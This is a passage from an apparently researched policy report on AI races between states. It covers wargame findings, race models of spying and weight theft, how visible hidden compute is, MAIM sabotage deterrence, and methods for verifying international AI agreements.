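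Players also lied about their intentions. In most games, teams secretly did things they had publicly condemned. For example, a company might sign a treaty against advancing the most capable models and then continue the work privately. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

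In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned from published research or spying how close the leader was, and attacked to stop it from finishing. Fearon's account of the commitment problem predicts such attacks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up military forces seemed to cause less instability than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams have to build armies in public but can often build cyber power in secret. If they are right, visibility itself reduces instability. But players also seemed to think that cyber attacks broke fewer rules than military ones, so cyber power may have caused more instability because they were more willing to use it.

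No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Companies worked hard to persuade governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end. Better outcomes usually came from cooperation between the two governments or from a pause before the most advanced systems existed.

### How far to trust the games

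These findings are the impressions of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the paper. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. A colleague led them through a structured discussion of what they remembered. They report that events happened "often" or "in quite a few games", without giving counts. Many of the games probably differed from the ones they remembered best.

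The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour. Teams could take secret actions on every turn, each had a score for cyber power, and they could win by accumulating power, so players were likely to try hacking. The dice and the facilitator determined how often it worked. A game also lasts only a few hours, and its players face no real losses.

Most of the players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI risk. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. This may reflect how such people imagine the Chinese government more than how it would behave.

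### What spying does to the models

Each model fixes in advance who knows what, but the players of Intelligence Rising spent much of their effort trying to change who knew what. None of the three kinds of race covers the result of successful spying, where the spy knows both sides' progress and the victim knows only its own.

In the simple model of a two-team race with capabilities between 0 and 1, undetected spying makes the race slightly safer. Suppose one team learns the other's capability, and the other suspects nothing and behaves as it would in a private race. The spying team then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win and gives up no more. Compared with the private race, the average chance of avoiding disaster rises from 1/3 to 3/8 with enmity at 1, and from 4/9 to 13/27 with enmity at 0.5.

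Stealing the weights has a different effect, because it closes the gap between the teams. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader has a capability of 0.9, and a thief matches it by copying its system. If the victim doesn't notice, it continues with a safety of 0.6, and the thief can win with a safety just below that. If the victim finds out and both sides know they are level, the formula for a public race gives a safety of zero, because neither has a lead. So the danger comes from the discovery of the theft. Safety falls all the way to zero only because the model leaves out luck, but late discoveries often caused instability in Intelligence Rising too.

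Secrecy that fails at the last moment may therefore be worse than either lasting secrecy or early openness. If a state is open about a wide lead from the start, its rival might accept the gap or agree to a bargain. If the state hides its lead until somebody steals its work, it could end up in a close public race near the finish, where leads are probably most decisive.

### Where the models and the games agree

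In both the race models and the games, a close race between hostile rivals is the most dangerous kind, and reducing hostility helps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when research was all public, companies nearly always raced as fast as they could. The models predict the same for close rivals when small leads are decisive. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is worth having also fits the games that ended well, but the players found cooperation much harder to achieve than a one-in-nine chance would suggest.

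This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the work isn't independent. The first structured version of Intelligence Rising came out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks in Intelligence Rising to support their claim that a race could cause a war. All of this work also assumes that advanced AI would bring an enormous advantage. If Lindsay or Weisiger is right that it wouldn't, states would have much less reason to cut corners or attack.

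A government cannot learn from the models or the games how hostile its rival is, or how much a month's lead is worth. Researchers who assume different values for these can get different answers about secrecy from the same equations, as the table of private and public races shows. The games can show that a move is possible and that intelligent people sometimes choose it, but not how likely a real president is to choose it when lives are at risk.

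Disclosure is also unrealistically easy in all of them. In the public races, everyone knows the true capabilities by assumption. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator knows what every team has done and can reveal it with complete authority. Real governments have nobody in that position, so they must judge a rival's progress from the evidence they can collect.

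## How much of a rival's AI programme can be seen

Evidence about hardware is the easiest to collect, because frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which need buildings and electricity. By counting the chips, a rival can learn how much computing a state can do, but much less about what the state has achieved with it.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of an H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and keep records of their sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, and the largest is probably much smaller, since the missing chips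 probably have many owners.

Outsiders can also estimate a whole country's stock of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two such estimates for China. One added up the chips that Chinese buyers had obtained by every possible route, and the other worked backwards from the compute the country's models need for training and serving users. The analysts compared results only after finishing, and both estimates were roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

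China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares this with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Most of the gap is probably because the list includes only machines whose owners submit results, and measures them at a higher precision than AI needs. If the ministry counts low-precision operations, its total equals about 1.9 million H100s, which is less than the two outside estimates.

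Large data centres are visible from space. Epoch AI estimates their power, computing capacity and cost from satellite images and building permits. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an analyst can count a building's cooling units and estimate how many chips they could cool. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Strider, a company that sells this kind of intelligence, and the Special Competitive Studies Project had listed 207 Chinese AI data centres with their addresses and capacity. One of them was about 30 yards underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) was the first serious investigation of how easily outsiders could detect such sites.

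*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious about sites that a state deliberately hides. It can't rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it says one would be hard to conceal.

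Electricity use mainly helps reveal the largest sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, and notes that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply that much in secret. A site with 10,000 chips would need only 13 megawatts. That wouldn't make it stand out, because by one 2023 estimate the world had about 500 data centres with more than 10 megawatts.

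The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, if each chip runs at 40% of its maximum speed.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | About 9½ months |
| 42,000 (1.5% of China's estimated total) | 55 megawatts | About 10 weeks |
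| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | About 4 weeks |

A state could train a fairly strong model at a site that its rivals might miss, although it would struggle to keep up with an open programme that used millions of chips. It could also divide the work among several sites, each too small to notice. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a DeepMind method that cut the bandwidth needed between distant training sites about a hundredfold.

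### People, papers and released models

Hiring shows the direction of a programme better than its progress. A company that recruits many chip designers is probably designing a chip, but its job advertisements won't show whether the chip works. A secret project can also recruit privately, as the Shenzhen lithography effort did when it gave staff false names.

Scientific papers reveal only the methods that researchers chose to publish. A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists were no longer publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that they were working on a bomb. A similar stop would reveal much less about the leading American AI companies, because they had mostly stopped publishing their advances by 2024.

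Outsiders can test a released model, but the results show only the minimum its developer can do. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines what might happen when a Chinese laboratory builds a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview. In one version, the model never leaves laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Rivals who tested China's public models would then see no improvement, even as the country's actual capabilities grew.

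The most direct evidence of a rival's progress is in its developers' messages and test results. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers found that attackers could steal or spy on models even in the most advanced American data centres. But even a spy who reads every message learns only what the developers know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can't predict how well their next model will find software flaws. They may also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools.

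### Estimates for a covert project

The most detailed public estimate of whether a state could hide an AI project comes from Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and send auditors into each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a blogger who helped write the scenario, says the group expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and searches for large sites. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

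The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. Because this estimate combines two events, it doesn't show how likely detection is. A project with a 90% chance of staying hidden and a 10% chance of progressing fast enough would have a 9% chance of success, and so would one with a 30% chance of each.

The estimate also assumes access that no government has today, including inspectors in chip factories. The hidden share could also be larger. *How to Catch a GPU* expects a million chips, about 5% of all those produced, to remain unaccounted for. The same share of China's estimated stock would be 140,000 H100-equivalents instead of 42,000. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about them.

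A reader of the group's blog raised another objection. China might join the agreement and cheat by running a covert project, even if it expected the project to fail, because the agreement would slow down the United States in the meantime.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts want states to use what they can see of each other's AI programmes to deter bids for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a state building superintelligence could gain sole control of it and dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project to build it before it was finished, and states that expect this have little reason to start one.

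A state could act against a rival's AI programme in escalating steps. It would start by spying, then have hackers or insiders secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. It could then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally strike data centres with missiles or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still reach it.

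MAIM depends on rivals being able to observe each other's AI programmes. A government that threatens sabotage has to notice a dangerous project in time and tell it from a data centre that runs a chatbot for customers. The other side has to be able to show that its work is harmless, or holding back won't protect it from attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest something like the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory.

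The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that observation would be good enough. He makes four objections in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because new algorithms or better use of data may matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Each side might then strike early because it expects the other to.
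- Development is spread over many companies and sites, at least a dozen companies in the United States alone, which is too much for intelligence agencies to watch closely.
- Spying can itself cause escalation, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods. States may also spread false information to make their programmes look less advanced.

Arnold worries that a missed project could let a rival win, and that a false alarm could start a war over something harmless, such as a national cloud computing scheme. False alarms could easily be more common than missed projects. Suppose that one of 500 large data centres holds a dangerous project, and that a monitoring system would recognise it 90% of the time but wrongly flag 5% of the others. The system would raise about 25 false alarms and at most one true one.

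### The DeepSeek surprise

Arnold's main example of failed monitoring is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming, and within days Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single trading session. Arnold quotes a Cipher Brief article saying that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The article infers that intelligence agencies had given them little warning, though the officials may have overlooked a warning that the public never saw.

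DeepSeek had not hidden its progress. It offered a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published its report on V3, the model it built R1 on, in December. The surprise is therefore better evidence that officials weren't paying attention than that concealment works.

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips. That is about a fifth of the number in the smallest site that intelligence services could be expected to find, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A state that relied on satellites to watch large data centres could have missed the training run, even though DeepSeek made no effort to conceal it.

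DeepSeek's example doesn't show that a small hidden cluster could overtake the leaders. Its figures left out earlier research, and it already knew that the approach worked because OpenAI had shown a similar model about four months before R1 appeared.

### Red lines that a rival can check

Hendrycks has proposed a clear red line for MAIM, which a state would cross by running a large fleet of AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this line comes too late, because a state that crosses it might gain a decisive advantage soon afterwards. A state could also approach the line gradually without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, with human researchers still in charge, may be an example of this.

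MIRI also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspection. But to make the threat credible, a state has to know when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspection to know that. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could check compliance more easily, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. DeepSeek's small cluster suggests that the permitted number of chips would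 also have to be very low.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor observation makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines can work even if they are vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

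The uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a government that has already prepared its sabotage can act on a mistake more quickly. The power grid is also a poor comparison for a secret AI project. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, so a rival would be unsure only how the United States would respond, whereas the United States might not know that anything had happened in a secret AI project.

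Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state would reveal hostile intentions by rejecting inspection and protecting its data centres against sabotage. But Aschenbrenner recommends much the same protection to prevent the theft of model weights, so a careful laboratory and an aggressive one could look alike from outside.

### What inspection exposes

Inspectors could settle some of these doubts, but states have good reasons to keep them out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection has to prove that a state is keeping an agreement without revealing enough to endanger its security, and that often no level of inspection does both. They find this problem in the interwar arms competition, the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

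Suppose an agreement to limit AI training is worth 10 to each of two states. A state that cheats gains 30 if undetected and nothing if inspectors catch it. Inspectors then have to catch at least two thirds of cheats, or a state will gain more on average by cheating than by complying. If inspections that thorough expose secrets worth 8 to each state, both still gain 2 from the agreement. If the secrets are worth 12, neither state will sign, even though both want the limit.

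*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, gives two reasons why the problem is worse for some technologies. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy.

Long-range missiles are relatively easy to monitor, since analysts can count their silos in satellite images. Uranium enrichment is harder, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. However, a country has few enrichment plants, and inspectors can visit them without learning much about the country's other activities. General-purpose AI is harder still, because its military and civilian uses look alike and people use it almost everywhere.

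Most narrow military systems are easier to identify. An inspector who saw the training images for the missile-launcher detector would know what it was for, and the software that guides an attack drone to its target is usually inside the drone. Exceptions include a vehicle recogniser that could either count traffic or pick targets.

The weights of a general model look the same whether a hospital or an army is using it. To establish the model's purpose, an inspector would have to find out who uses it, what they ask it and which databases it can search. An army's records of this use would contain war plans and intelligence reports, so the evidence the inspector needed would be among the army's most valuable secrets.

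The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November would be even harder to verify. An inspector would have to know whether an officer had seriously considered a model's recommendation or approved it after a glance, and a record of the approval might look the same in both cases.

### Ways to verify without exposing everything

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, some for finding covert projects and others for checking organisations and chips that states have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, which use security features built into chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and information from staff. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

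Some ways of monitoring a rival's AI programme don't need the rival's cooperation. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to track AI computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year.

The AI Futures Project hopes to use equipment at declared sites that shows whether a data centre is training models or only running them. *Plan A* also calls for more work on modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. It calls for more work on reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that protect secrets, though these are more speculative.

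| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and sales records | Where most chips and large data centres are | In use |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | What staff think a project has achieved | Within a year |
| Monitoring equipment in declared data centres | Whether the chips are training a model | One to two years of development |
| Modifying data centres so they can't train models | That declared chips only run existing models | Partly under way |
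| AI auditors | Whether a site obeys the rules, without revealing how it works | Speculative |
| Reliable lie detectors | Whether staff know of a hidden project | Speculative |

An AI auditor could in principle remove much of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. Two governments would agree on the auditing software and install it on a sealed computer inside a data centre. The software would read the code and records there, report only whether the site was complying, and then delete what it had read. In the example above, it might catch two thirds of cheats while exposing almost nothing.

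Each government would first have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the program, and that the data centre was giving it genuine records. The auditor also couldn't inspect undeclared sites. Finding those still depends on intelligence work, and 10,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building remain hard to detect.

### Whether AI will shorten the life of secrets

AI may also change how long secrets last. Pruet and colleagues think it could make a state's own secrets harder to keep and a rival's secrets harder to discover.

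Besides inferring secrets from other evidence, an AI model might break the codes that protect them. Intelligence agencies can already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later with a quantum computer. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that such a computer could break common codes, so governments have had decades to prepare replacements. If AI found a new mathematical attack on a code, governments might get no warning. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years and weapon designs indefinitely, and a rival may already have stored encrypted messages about these secrets.

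*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make it cheap to collect intelligence by technical means and may weaken secure communications. It also predicts that AI will produce so much noise and disinformation that human spies will become more valuable. But meeting those spies could become riskier, because a counterintelligence service could use AI to predict where the meetings will happen.

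Important research may instead move into data centres, where outsiders can see very little. Pruet and colleagues note that science has always needed many people and large investments, which gave rivals some idea of what was being done. A data centre used to work out how to find submarines may look exactly like one used to answer customers' questions.

If AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could automate AI research in secret, and observes that leaks become more likely as more people know. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then 63% if 1,000 people know, and about 5% if 50 do.

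The move into data centres probably matters more for hiding AI capabilities than the shorter life of secrets does. A state with a six-month lead has to hide it for only six months, so it loses little if AI lets a rival read its messages five years later. The rival would need to see inside the programme while the lead still existed. Models like Claude Mythos Preview might eventually make that possible by breaking into the developer's computers.
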